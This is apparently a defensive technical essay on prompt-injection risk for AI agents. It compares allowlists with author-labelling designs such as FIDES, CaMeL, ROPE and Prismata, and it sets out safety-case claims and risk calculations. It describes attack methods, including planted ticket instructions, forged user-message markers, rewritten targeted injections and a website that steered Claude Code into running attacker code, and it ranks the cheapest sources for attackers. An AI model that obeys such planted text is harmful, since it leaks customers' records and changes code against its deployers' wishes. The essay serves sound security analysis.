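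Products also show fewer permission prompts for approved sources. Claude Code, for example, stops prompting about a host once the user has permanently allowed it, though that prompt only ever covered the connection, not the page's contents. Vendors say little publicly about whether any product stops scanning pages on allowlisted domains for injections, so deployers should ask. If a scanner stops four out of five injections that would otherwise succeed, turning it off for approved domains makes an injection there five times as likely to succeed.

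### Current success rates

The best current models resist most single attempts, but attackers can try again. The figures below come from several tests, so they shouldn't be used to rank models across tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report the first two rows. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) covers the next three, which Anthropic published, including the result for its competitor OpenAI. The last two come from an independent tracker run by the security company Gray Swan, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

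| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% within 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 2.3% within 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open-weight) | – | 94.3% within 15 |

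A deployer can't calculate the second column from the first. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 99 percent of the time, but the measured rate was 63 percent. Attacks apparently almost always fail in some situations and succeed within a few attempts in others.

Results also depend on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when it operated a screen with safeguards on, it failed within 200 attempts 57.1 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in a simple terminal program and tried them on the same models in Claude Code and Codex, where only 22.4 percent worked.

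Developers now report that no attacks succeed on some fixed tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. OpenAI said in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so it trained a model to find new attacks.

Attacks written for a particular model or task can succeed where standard ones fail:

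- Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write injections against GPT-4o, then used it on GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 33.3 percent of 30 cases, while three standard attacks in the same places never succeeded. One successful text imitated the start of a new message from the user, which the agent's software could prevent by removing such markers from outside text.
- GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed none of 40 standard attacks that Chang and colleagues tried. They had another model rewrite each one to stay on the user's topic, apply only under a certain condition and alter details of the task without adding new actions. Seven of the 40 then succeeded.
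- Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes how Rehberger attacked Claude Code's auto mode, which had resisted all 720 attempts in the test Anthropic commissioned. He succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample. His website never asked the agent to do anything harmful, but was arranged so that the agent's own reasonable steps ended with it running his code.

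### Fewer encounters, more success per encounter

Suppose the software company's agent would meet 200 planted instructions a year on the open web and obey 1 percent of them, which makes two successful attacks. An allowlist cuts the encounters tenfold, to 20, but the remaining text is in places where the agent obeys 2.6 times as often. The expected number of successes is then

20 × 0.026 = 0.52,

or about one every two years. The list has still removed 74 percent of the risk. The 2.6 is borrowed from GPT-5.4's behaviour with different kinds of file, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for approved and unapproved websites.

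If the company also turns off the scanner that stopped four out of five attacks, the expected number of successful attacks rises fivefold to 2.6 a year. With the scanner on and no allowlist, it would have been two.

This multiplication works only for untargeted attackers. A targeted attacker starts with the approved sources, so the tenfold reduction may disappear. The attacker can also choose the most effective place and rewrite the text after each failure, so the success rate isn't fixed either. Choosing a good place takes little skill. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a fixed ranking of places based on past success did about as well overall as asking GPT-5.4 to choose one for each task. A risk calculation has to treat the two kinds of attacker separately.

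## Checking who wrote the content

Fei and colleagues proved that wording alone can't expose a good forgery, so a control stricter than a domain list needs independent evidence of who wrote each piece of text. Several recent designs collect that evidence and use it to decide what the text may influence.

### Biba's rules

The idea goes back to 1977, when Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation described a way to protect computer systems from untrustworthy data. In his model, every program and all data have an integrity level, and a program may not read data below its own level or change data above it. *SPA* (2026), which presents a defence for long-running agents, summarises the aim as preventing low-integrity data from influencing actions that require higher integrity.

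An agent that strictly followed the reading rule could never open a customer's ticket. Some designs therefore let the agent read low-integrity text but lower the agent's integrity level when it does, which limits what it can change afterwards. This is close to David C's principle of reduced privileges.

Software enforces such rules by labeling data, a method called information-flow control. An integrity label shows how much the data's author is trusted, and a confidentiality label shows who may see the data. The labels stay attached as programs copy and combine the data, and the software checks them before it allows an action.

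### One ticket with labels

Suppose customer A of the software company files a ticket about a misprinted invoice and plants instructions in it for the agent to put customer B's record in its reply and to change the company's code.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft design called FIDES that could handle this ticket. When an agent combines two pieces of data, FIDES marks the result as untrusted if either piece was. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result. The company's agent would go through these steps:

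| Step | Integrity of the agent's context | Who may see the context | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company tells the agent to answer the ticket | Trusted | Anyone | All tools available |
| The agent reads A's ticket | Untrusted | Staff and A | No more code changes |
| It loads A's record | Untrusted | Staff and A | It may still reply to A |
| It obeys the planted text and loads B's record | Untrusted | Staff | It may no longer reply to A |
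| It tries to send B's record to A | Untrusted | Staff | Blocked, because A may not read B's record |
| It tries to change the code | Untrusted | Staff | Blocked, because untrusted text may have influenced the decision |

The list of readers shrinks at the fourth step because {staff, A} ∩ {staff, B} = {staff}. Ordinary software enforces both blocks, so they work even if the planted text has completely fooled the model.

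The rules also block useful work when A is honest. If the ticket correctly describes a fault in the code, the agent still can't fix it, because it learned of the fault from untrusted text. An employee would have to confirm the fault and start a new task. The agent can answer A only because the company decided that a reply must go to the right reader but doesn't require a trusted context. If replies also required a trusted context, the agent couldn't answer any ticket it had read.

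### Filtering by author

The simplest design removes text by untrusted authors before the agent reads it. Meta proposed this for its internal coding agent, with a person reviewing wrongly removed items and releasing them to the agent, but gave no measurements.

GitHub's integrity filter for Agentic Workflows does something similar. GitHub Next describes five levels of integrity, which the software assigns from the author's role in the project and from whether a maintainer has endorsed the text:

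- **merged**, for changes that are now part of the project's main code, whoever wrote them;
- **approved**, for text by the project's owners, members and collaborators, and for everything in private repositories;
- **unapproved**, for text by other contributors;
- **none**, for text by people with no history in the project;
- **blocked**, for text by users the deployer has banned.

A gateway removes any content below the deployer's minimum level. With the minimum set to "approved", the agent in Invariant Labs' attack would never have received the stranger's issue. GitHub's tool server has had a simpler version, called lockdown mode, since December 2025. In public repositories, it shows the agent only text by people with permission to push code there (GitHub, 2025).

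GitHub hasn't published how many attacks either feature stops or how many tasks fail because of it. How much the filtering hinders an agent depends on its job. An agent that reviews code needs little content from strangers, but one that sorts bug reports may be useless without it. For that job, GitHub suggests the unapproved level, which an attacker might reach with one accepted typo fix. The gateway logs every item it removes, so a deployer can at least count what the agent missed.

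Maintainers can also release a stranger's text by adding a label to it or, if the deployer turns this on, by giving it a thumbs-up. A maintainer who gives a thumbs-up only to thank someone for a useful comment could release hidden text along with it.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Filtering doesn't help an agent whose job is to read strangers' text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets such an agent use the text without letting the text choose its actions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it divides the work:

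1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts the values that the plan needs.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks this record against a policy.

If a user asks for a report to be sent to the address in some meeting notes, text planted in the notes can't add a step to the plan. It can still supply a false address, but the interpreter records that the address came from the notes, and a policy can forbid sending a confidential report to it.

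CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a common set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and agents using it completed about as many tasks as before. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in the messaging tasks even without its policies. In that test, keeping the planner away from outside text was apparently enough to stop the attacks.

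The plan is also CaMeL's weakness, because the privileged model has to write it before seeing any results. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared CaMeL with their own design on AgentDyn, a newer test whose tasks require an agent to replan as it works. CaMeL completed none of the tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises the separate concern that writing the plans in a restricted form of Python makes it hard to prove firm guarantees about the flow of data.

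FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text and shows the planning model only a placeholder. The planning model can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the text, so its context stays trusted. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the text in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight categories carries three, which is far too little to hold planted instructions. The software company's agent could learn this way that a ticket reports a printing fault, then look for the fault on its own.

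Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks on, none succeeded against either that agent or FIDES. The checks were expensive, as these completion rates without any attack show, in percent:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
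| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On a simple average, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84 to 42 percent, and FIDES raised it to 50. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures were by design. Several banking tasks, for example, told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. A company that wants its agent to follow procedures on a wiki would have the same problem unless it labelled those pages as trusted.

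The perfect security score is partly due to how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the test used it. A deployer doesn't have a list of future attacks, and might label as trusted a field that an attacker later finds a way to write in.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced FIDES's policy with different software. Its agent completed only 33.2 percent of AgentDojo tasks, and 0.6 percent of attacks succeeded. With a looser policy based on the origin of data, the agent completed 62.5 percent of tasks, and 0.9 percent of attacks succeeded. With only AgentDojo's built-in defence, those figures were 83.7 and 14.1 percent. The looser policy therefore kept nearly all of the protection of FIDES's policy while the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks.

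Some work is lost because labels spread too far. Software can't determine which inputs a model used, so it normally gives the output the most restrictive combination of their labels. After enough steps, almost everything is labeled untrusted and secret, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected an output and drops the other labels. In its test, a policy using these estimates blocked all 34 attack calls. The estimates can be wrong, though, and the method kept the labels on almost all, but not all, of the attack data.

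*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive tools to separate agents can reduce the number of tasks lost. The software company could start by splitting its agent in two, so that reading a billing complaint no longer stops work on unrelated code.

### ROPE

ROPE, which Ma and colleagues published in August 2026, doesn't label the agent's whole context. It checks the values that could do harm in a tool call, such as the recipient of an email or a payment. Depending on the task, it accepts such a value from up to three kinds of source:

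- the user's request, or the user's own account identity;
- content from a source the user named, if the platform has authenticated it, such as an email from a verified sender;
- protected parts of the user's own records, such as the platform's log of past payments.

Before the task starts, a model that sees only trusted information chooses which of these sources may supply each sensitive value. Ordinary software then allows a call only if

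x_p ∈ A_p for every sensitive value p,

where x_p is the value that the agent proposes and A_p is the set of values the rule accepts. For most rules, the proposed value has to appear whole in an accepted source. A trusted message that mentions notexample.com, for instance, doesn't approve example.com. The check ignores everything else about the text, so an attacker gains nothing against it by rewording an injection.

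Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. ROPE cut the attack success rate from 49.6 to 0.3 percent, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 46.7 to 36.7 percent. Completion was 18.3 percent with DRIFT, the best competing strict defence. Results were similar with three other models, although none of the four was a leading model by the time of the study.

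Across both benchmarks and all models, 215 of 411 attack-free tasks failed. ROPE had refused a call in 96 of these, and in 83 of the 96 the value the agent needed appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. In one of these tasks, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number was printed only on the bill. ROPE couldn't distinguish the real number from a forged one, so the bill went unpaid. The software company's agent would similarly refuse to send a customer's data to a new email address that appeared only in a ticket, even if the customer really had changed addresses.

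The model that sets the rules has to be capable. Claude Opus 4.8 loosened two of the default rules across the 60 AgentDyn tasks, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and the attack success rate rose to 5.8 percent. Forbidding any loosening brought the rate to zero for every model tried, but with the cheaper models the agent completed only 15 to 18 percent of its tasks.

### Prismata

Checking the values in a tool call works when the call names a recipient or an amount. A browser agent just clicks on things, and the same kind of click might buy a product, publish a comment or change a password. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), a design from UC Berkeley, labels the parts of the page instead.

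A web page is a tree of nested containers. For each button, link or form field, Prismata takes the path from the top of the tree to that element. It gives a model only this path and the user's task, and the model determines whether the task requires the element. A planted review is normally on another branch, so it isn't in the model's input when the model determines whether the agent may open the account settings.

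Prismata also labels each part of the page by who wrote it: the site's developer, a user, an outside seller or an advertiser. It reads each path from the top, one layer at a time, so a heading such as "Reviews" marks everything beneath it as users' text before the labelling model reads any of that text. Following Biba, Prismata never gives an element more trust than its container. It then removes content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest of the untrusted content read-only.

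This works only if web pages are built that way. Villa and Tan had language models label 5,664 pages and found 90,408 paths to untrusted content. Only 1,086 of these, or 1.2 percent, led to something an agent could click or fill in, and all but 94 of those had a warning sign such as a heading higher up. Of the 94, 79 were ordinary links, and following a link shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. That leaves 15 cases, or 0.017 percent of the paths. The count depends on the models' labels. It also describes ordinary pages, so an attacker who looked for the unusual cases would find them more often.

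The researchers then ran an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini on WebArena, a set of working copies of shops, forums and other sites. Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 percent. When there was no attack, it also reduced task completion from 29.9 to 26.6 percent, a drop of about one-ninth. During attacks, the agent completed 23.0 percent of tasks with Prismata, compared with 4.5 percent without it.

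All three attacks behind those averages were pop-ups that imitated advertisements. The evidence on comments and other planted text is thinner. In a separate test, an attack that tried to misuse a site's own features succeeded only once without Prismata, so there was almost nothing to prevent. Prismata also raised the cost of model requests by 47 percent, even with saved labels. The combined time for all requests was about 2.5 times as long, although some ran at the same time.

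### What each design still trusts

All of these designs need someone to decide which authors to trust, and none reliably detects when a trusted author passes on text from an untrusted one.

| Design | Who assigns labels | What has to be sound | If a trusted author quotes a stranger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub's filter | GitHub's software, from account roles and maintainers' endorsements | Maintainers' judgement and accounts | The agent reads the quotation as approved text |
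| CaMeL and FIDES | The deployer, for each tool or field | The user's request and the deployer's labels | The quotation gets the label of the message or field it is in |
| ROPE | The platform, from verified identities and records | Authentication, records and a complete list of sensitive values | A forged value can pass if a named sender forwards it |
| Prismata | Language models, from the page's structure | The site's owner, and accurate headings and code | The quotation can count as the owner's text |

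Trusted authors very often quote text that someone else wrote. Dependabot, for example, usually copies an outside project's release notes into the updates it proposes, and GitHub's filter treats Dependabot as a trusted author. An employee who pastes a supplier's guide into the wiki does the same by hand. A wiki could store pasted text as a separate item with its own label, but someone would first have to record where the text came from.

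*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation could justify looser restrictions. A valid signature shows who signed a manual, but a deployer would still need to know how the signer handles outside contributions. Stolen accounts defeat author checks more directly. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will label the attacker's comments as approved.

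In a private repository, GitHub also treats all text as approved and runs no filter by default, so the filter can't close the privilege gap between employees.

### False information

Labels restrict what an agent does, but an agent may be able to give a false answer without taking a restricted action. Suppose a customer wrongly writes in a ticket that a security setting has to be off for invoices to print. The agent might repeat this to the next customer who asks. The labels wouldn't block the reply, because the agent is allowed to send it, it goes to the right person, and it contains no private data.

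Each design allows this. In FIDES, a planted email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the agent will deliver it if the policy allows untrusted text in the message. Villa and Tan exclude fake reviews that persuade an agent to choose a worse product, because reading reviews is part of the task. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the problems its Rule of Two doesn't solve.

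Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their standard tests. In 23, the harm was entirely in the agent's answer to the user, such as a recommendation for a hotel that the attacker was promoting. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient. For example, one user asked the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the agent also sent the colleague a phishing link from the article. In the remaining seven, the user had let a sensitive value be set entirely by text that an attacker could write.

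A stricter policy could require every statement in a reply to come from trusted text, but the software company's agent could then tell customers very little about their own tickets. Showing the integrity label with the answer is more practical, because it lets an employee see that advice about a security setting came from a customer. That helps only if a person reads the answer before acting on it.

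### Use in products by late 2026

Some of these methods are now available outside research. In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels content automatically and checks the labels before a sensitive tool runs. GitHub's filter is on by default, at the approved level, for agentic workflows in public repositories, but a deployer has to turn on lockdown mode in the tool server. The workflows also record which data came from private repositories, but GitHub Next says they don't yet use those records to prevent leaks.

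CaMeL, ROPE and Prismata seem to have remained research designs. Microsoft has released FIDES, but the release doesn't show how many companies use it. Its announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), claims that most agents in production still depend on a defensive system prompt or a homemade allowlist. Microsoft had a product to promote, but no public survey seems to contradict this claim.

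Most systems don't pass on the information these designs need. Ma and colleagues note that many platforms track who sent a message or changed a record, but coverage is uneven and the agent's software often doesn't receive this information. GitHub can label comments because it has a record of each author's role in the project. Labelling is also fairly easy for the software company's ticket queue, since the login reliably identifies the customer and everything the customer typed is untrusted.

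The wiki would take more work because the company would have to decide which pages and authors may influence a code change. Labelling the whole wiki as trusted would avoid that work, but the agent would then be no better protected from a bad wiki page than it was with the original allowlist.

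## What a deployer can claim, and the evidence it needs

Few companies could label every author in their systems today, so many will keep relying on an allowlist for some time. What they can claim for the allowlist depends on how they argue that it makes the agent safe. Other industries write such arguments down as safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces their spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI.

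### How a safety case works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The software company could fill them in like this for one harm it wants to prevent:

| Part | What it contains | The company's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | An outcome | No customer can get another customer's records through the agent |
| Argument | Why the evidence is relevant and sufficient | The agent receives only the record of the customer whose ticket it is answering, so it has no other record to send |
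| Evidence | Tests, records and stated assumptions | Planted tickets that ask for other customers' records; logs of every record loaded |
| Scope | The conditions under which the argument holds | This version of the agent, with its present tools, answering tickets |

The objective has to be an outcome. "The agent uses an allowlist" and "we tested the allowlist" describe a product and a process, and both could be true of an unsafe agent. An agent could also comply with a standard and still be unsafe. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, plans to adapt its catalogue of security controls to single-agent and multi-agent systems, and it circulated an outline for predictive AI in January 2026. A company that followed such a catalogue would have useful evidence, but it would still need an argument about its own agent.

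The company's argument also rests on an assumption, namely that the agent can't find customer records anywhere else. The shared drive holds spreadsheets, and one of them may well list customers. A specific reason why a claim might be false is called a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types:

- a rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false, such as the spreadsheet;
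- an undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example because the company has replaced the model since the tests;
- an undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning, so that the conclusion could be false even if all the evidence is sound.

A company can prove that its filter works and that GitHub still runs github.com, but this does not show that content on the site can be trusted, because strangers can write there.

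The gap is easy to miss because "approved" changes meaning within the company's argument. At the bottom it means that someone accepted a hostname, but at the top it means that the text is safe to act on. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist for finding defeaters, and one item is a term with a stricter meaning near the top of an argument than in the claims that support it. The checklist also recommends having someone on the team look for weaknesses in the argument throughout.

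Ideally, the company could build on a safety case for the model itself. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that customers would benefit from such cases, but that frontier model developers don't currently make them available. The company therefore has to rely on published tests of the model in other settings or run its own tests.

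### Five claims

The table ranks five claims a deployer might make by how much has to be true for each.

| Claim | Evidence required | Main defeater | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent contacts only listed hosts | An inventory of tools that fetch content, tests from inside the sandbox, and a record of connections from outside it | A tool that bypasses the filter | Supportable for a stated version and period |
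| Untargeted injections reach the agent less often | Counts of what the agent reads with and without the list, by type of author | The list removes mostly harmless text | Usually supportable, but the size of the reduction is an estimate |
| A targeted attacker must gain write access to a listed source | The evidence for the first claim, and a record of who can write in each source | Gaining write access may cost nothing | Supportable, but nearly worthless unless the deployer gives the cheapest way in |
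| Data can't reach attackers through listed destinations | A test of every destination for accounts, logs, forwarding and sharing | One destination where a stranger can receive data | Supportable only for a short list with tight limits on each entry |
| The agent meets no adversarial content | Proof that every author, account and supplier behind every item is sound | One hostile item | Not supportable for an agent that reads outsiders' text |

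*Safety cases for frontier AI* requires a case to specify the conditions under which its argument is valid, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a category for claims that safety holds only under specific constraints. Each supportable claim in the table belongs in that category. A deployer who leaves out the software version or the dates makes a broader claim than the evidence supports.

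The claim about untargeted injections is hard to verify because they are rare. If one item in 20,000 carries an injection, an agent that reads 2,000 items a month will encounter one about every ten months, so a company can't detect a change by comparing two months. It has to combine its own count of items with an outside rate, such as one from Google's published Common Crawl study. The total count can still mislead if some items are much more likely to carry injections than others. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 items are by strangers and carry nearly all the injections. A list that removes 1,800 items, but only 20 of those 100, cuts the agent's reading by 90 percent but its encounters with injections by only about 20 percent. The evidence should therefore count items by type of author.

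The claim that an attacker must gain write access to a listed source is true almost by definition if the agent reads only listed sources, because hostile text has to get into one of them. For the claim to hold, "gain write access" has to include filing a ticket, commenting on a bug report, or sending an employee a guide that they paste into the wiki, though many readers will take it to mean only breaking in.

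The software company can't currently make the claim about destinations, because of GitHub, the package registry and the ticket queue. With the fixes in the earlier table of destinations, it could make the narrower claim that no customer's data can reach another customer in a reply. OpenAI makes a similarly narrow promise about links, which covers leaks through a web address but nothing about the page itself.

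Two lines of evidence count against the strongest claim. Nobody can reliably certify a piece of text as harmless by inspecting it, as Fei and colleagues showed for forged records. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes a similar argument about any claim that an agent can't verify. Its theorem doesn't establish that every deployment will face such claims, because that depends on what the agent can check. For example, a company can verify one kind of claim by confirming each changed account number by telephone.

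The second concerns relying on the model to ignore hostile text, which deployers may be tempted to do as a fallback. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack against each of the 13 frontier models tested. The models differed sharply in how many attacks worked, so choosing a resistant one is worthwhile, but none can make up for a false claim about the content.

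LatticeFlow's *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, a vendor's version of a risk list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), has a control that treats all natural-language input as untrusted, including retrieved content, emails and calendar entries. A company that makes the strongest claim would have to explain to an auditor why that control doesn't apply to it.

### One sentence, rewritten

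A deployer's security summary might contain this sentence:

> Our agent reads only approved sources, so it is not exposed to prompt injection.

A supportable version would be longer:

> In tests of version 4.2 and in 30 days of network records, our agent contacted only its six listed sources. Outsiders can still write text that it reads, so we assume someone could hijack it. It can open only the record of the customer it is answering, and an employee approves every change it makes to our code.

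In the first version, only the word "so" expressed the trusted-content assumption. The second version uses the allowlist to support a claim about connections, and limits on the agent's powers to support its claims about harm. The software company's agent can look up any customer's record and push small fixes without approval. The company would have to change both before it could publish the second version.

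David C would probably prefer the second version too, since he tells security teams to be wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI's stated goal for ChatGPT is similarly limited: to prevent dangerous actions and transmissions from happening silently or without safeguards.

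### The weakest entry

Let c_i be the lowest cost to an attacker of putting text in source i where the agent will read it. The cost could be money, time or the risk of arrest, as long as the deployer measures every source in the same way. If L is the set of listed sources, a targeted attacker's cost C satisfies

C ≤ min c_i, over all i in L.

The attacker picks the easiest source. The sign is "at most" because an even easier route may exist outside the list, such as a fault in the filter. If the deployer adds a source j, the new bound is the smaller of c_j and the old bound. Adding a source can therefore lower the bound but never raise it, provided the agent still reads the old sources. For example, adding an impeccable source to a list that already contains a public forum doesn't make an attack through the forum any harder.

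For the software company, the ranking might look like this. The order of the last four is a judgement and would vary between companies.

| Source | Cheapest way in for an outsider | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support ticket queue | File a ticket | A few minutes |
| github.com | Open an account and comment on a project the agent follows | A few minutes more |
| Shared drive | Send a file that an employee or partner will save | A plausible document and some luck |
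| Company wiki | Get an employee to paste in prepared text, or steal a password | Days, with some risk of discovery |
| Package registry | Get an edit into the README of a package the company uses, or steal a publisher's token | Days to months |
| Vendor's documentation site | Break in, or find an abandoned subdomain that the list allows | Weeks, or a long wait |

The company's bound is a few minutes. Stricter rules for the wiki wouldn't change that, nor would removing the wiki, the drive, the registry and the vendor's site together. To defend against outsiders, the security team should work on the ticket queue and GitHub first. Employees are a different case, since they can edit the wiki about as quickly as a customer can file a ticket.

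The company can't close the ticket queue, but it can apply the rule to each agent separately. If one agent answers tickets and another fixes code, the coding agent's bound no longer depends on tickets. That bound would still be only a few minutes because of GitHub comments, so the company would also have to filter those by author. The easiest remaining way to reach the coding agent would then be a file on the shared drive. This assumes that the ticket agent can't pass customers' wording to the coding agent.

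The rule gives the effort needed for one attempt, and attempts can fail. If a ticket takes two minutes to write and each one independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker needs 100 tickets on average, which takes a little over three hours. A README might be harder to reach but work more often, as the placement study by Guo and colleagues suggests for some models and goals. A patient attacker would compare sources by c_i divided by the success rate, and might not choose the one that is easiest to write in.

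### Putting numbers on both kinds of attacker

The numbers in this example are invented. Without a list, the software company's agent reads 2,000 items a month, and one item in 20,000 carries an injection. The agent obeys 1 percent of the injections it reads. The list removes 90 percent of the items, and injections are equally common in the removed and remaining items. Separately, a targeted attacker files 50 hostile tickets, each with a 1 percent chance of success.

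| | Without the list | With the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items read in a month | 2,000 | 200 |
| Untargeted injections met in a month | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Successful untargeted attacks in a month | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Average time between successes | About 83 years | About 830 years |
| Chance that at least one of the 50 tickets succeeds | About 39% | About 39% |

The last row comes from 1 − 0.99⁵⁰. It is the same in both columns because the ticket queue is on the list.

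The list's overall benefit depends on how likely attackers are to target the company. If one targeted campaign is certain to happen in a year, adopting the list lowers the chance of at least one successful attack of either kind from 40.2 to 39.6 percent. If the chance of a campaign is only one in 50, the list lowers the combined risk from about 2.0 to 0.9 percent, a cut of more than half. A small, little-known firm may therefore benefit more from an allowlist than a bank does. Nobody has good figures for how often attackers target particular agents, so a deployer who quotes a single percentage for the benefit of a list has guessed how likely a targeted campaign is.

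The 39 percent also assumes that tickets succeed or fail independently, which wasn't true of the repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports the same pattern for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Five malicious tasks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, and trying each attack 25 times raised the average only to 80 percent because the tasks differed in difficulty.

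In the extreme case, exactly one of a hundred kinds of ticket always works and the rest never do. An attacker who sends the same ticket 50 times then has a 1 percent chance, because repeating it adds nothing, while one who tries 50 different kinds has a 50 percent chance. The odds also depend on the model. Anthropic's figure for a single attempt on Opus 5 was 0.2 percent, which gives about 10 percent for 50 tickets if the attempts are independent.

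Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is true enough for the decision at hand. The independence assumption is true enough to show that the list leaves the risk from tickets unchanged, since the two columns would match under any other assumption too. But it doesn't justify promising that the company's risk is 39 percent.

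CAISI also notes that averages can hide the tasks that matter most. One of its five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to email out a user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The company should therefore estimate the chance of each serious harm separately.

### What a clean record proves

Many deployers will have no incidents to report and will want to count that as evidence. It does count for something. Suppose the agent has read n items without an incident, and each item had the same independent probability p of causing one. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time satisfies

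(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The past rate was no higher than about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence.

With its allowlist, the software company's agent reads 2,400 items a year. After a year without incidents, the company can claim a rate of no more than one incident per 800 items, which would still allow an average of three incidents a year. The invented figures above imply a true rate of one in two million items for untargeted attacks. To confirm that rate from an incident-free record alone, the agent would have to read six million items, which would take 2,500 years.

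The bound also assumes that the company would have noticed every incident. If it notices only half, the bound doubles to six a year. A leak is easy to miss when the agent doesn't mention it in its answer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, for the third year in a row, although relatively few incidents are on record. OWASP (2026) says the list draws on thousands of real AI security incidents of all kinds. Practitioners evidently don't take a short record of injection incidents as a sign of low risk.

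Even a longer record wouldn't make p a fixed property of the agent, because p is an average over whoever wrote the text in the past. An attacker who turns up next month wasn't part of that sample, and can read the agent's replies and rewrite a ticket whose attack failed.

In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time against the same Claude model. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model using some of a test's office tasks, and the strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time on office tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in travel, messaging and banking environments that they weren't written for, so an attacker may not need to know a company's setup in detail. Newer models resist attacks much better, but a deployer who tests any model only with published attacks can still underestimate the risk.

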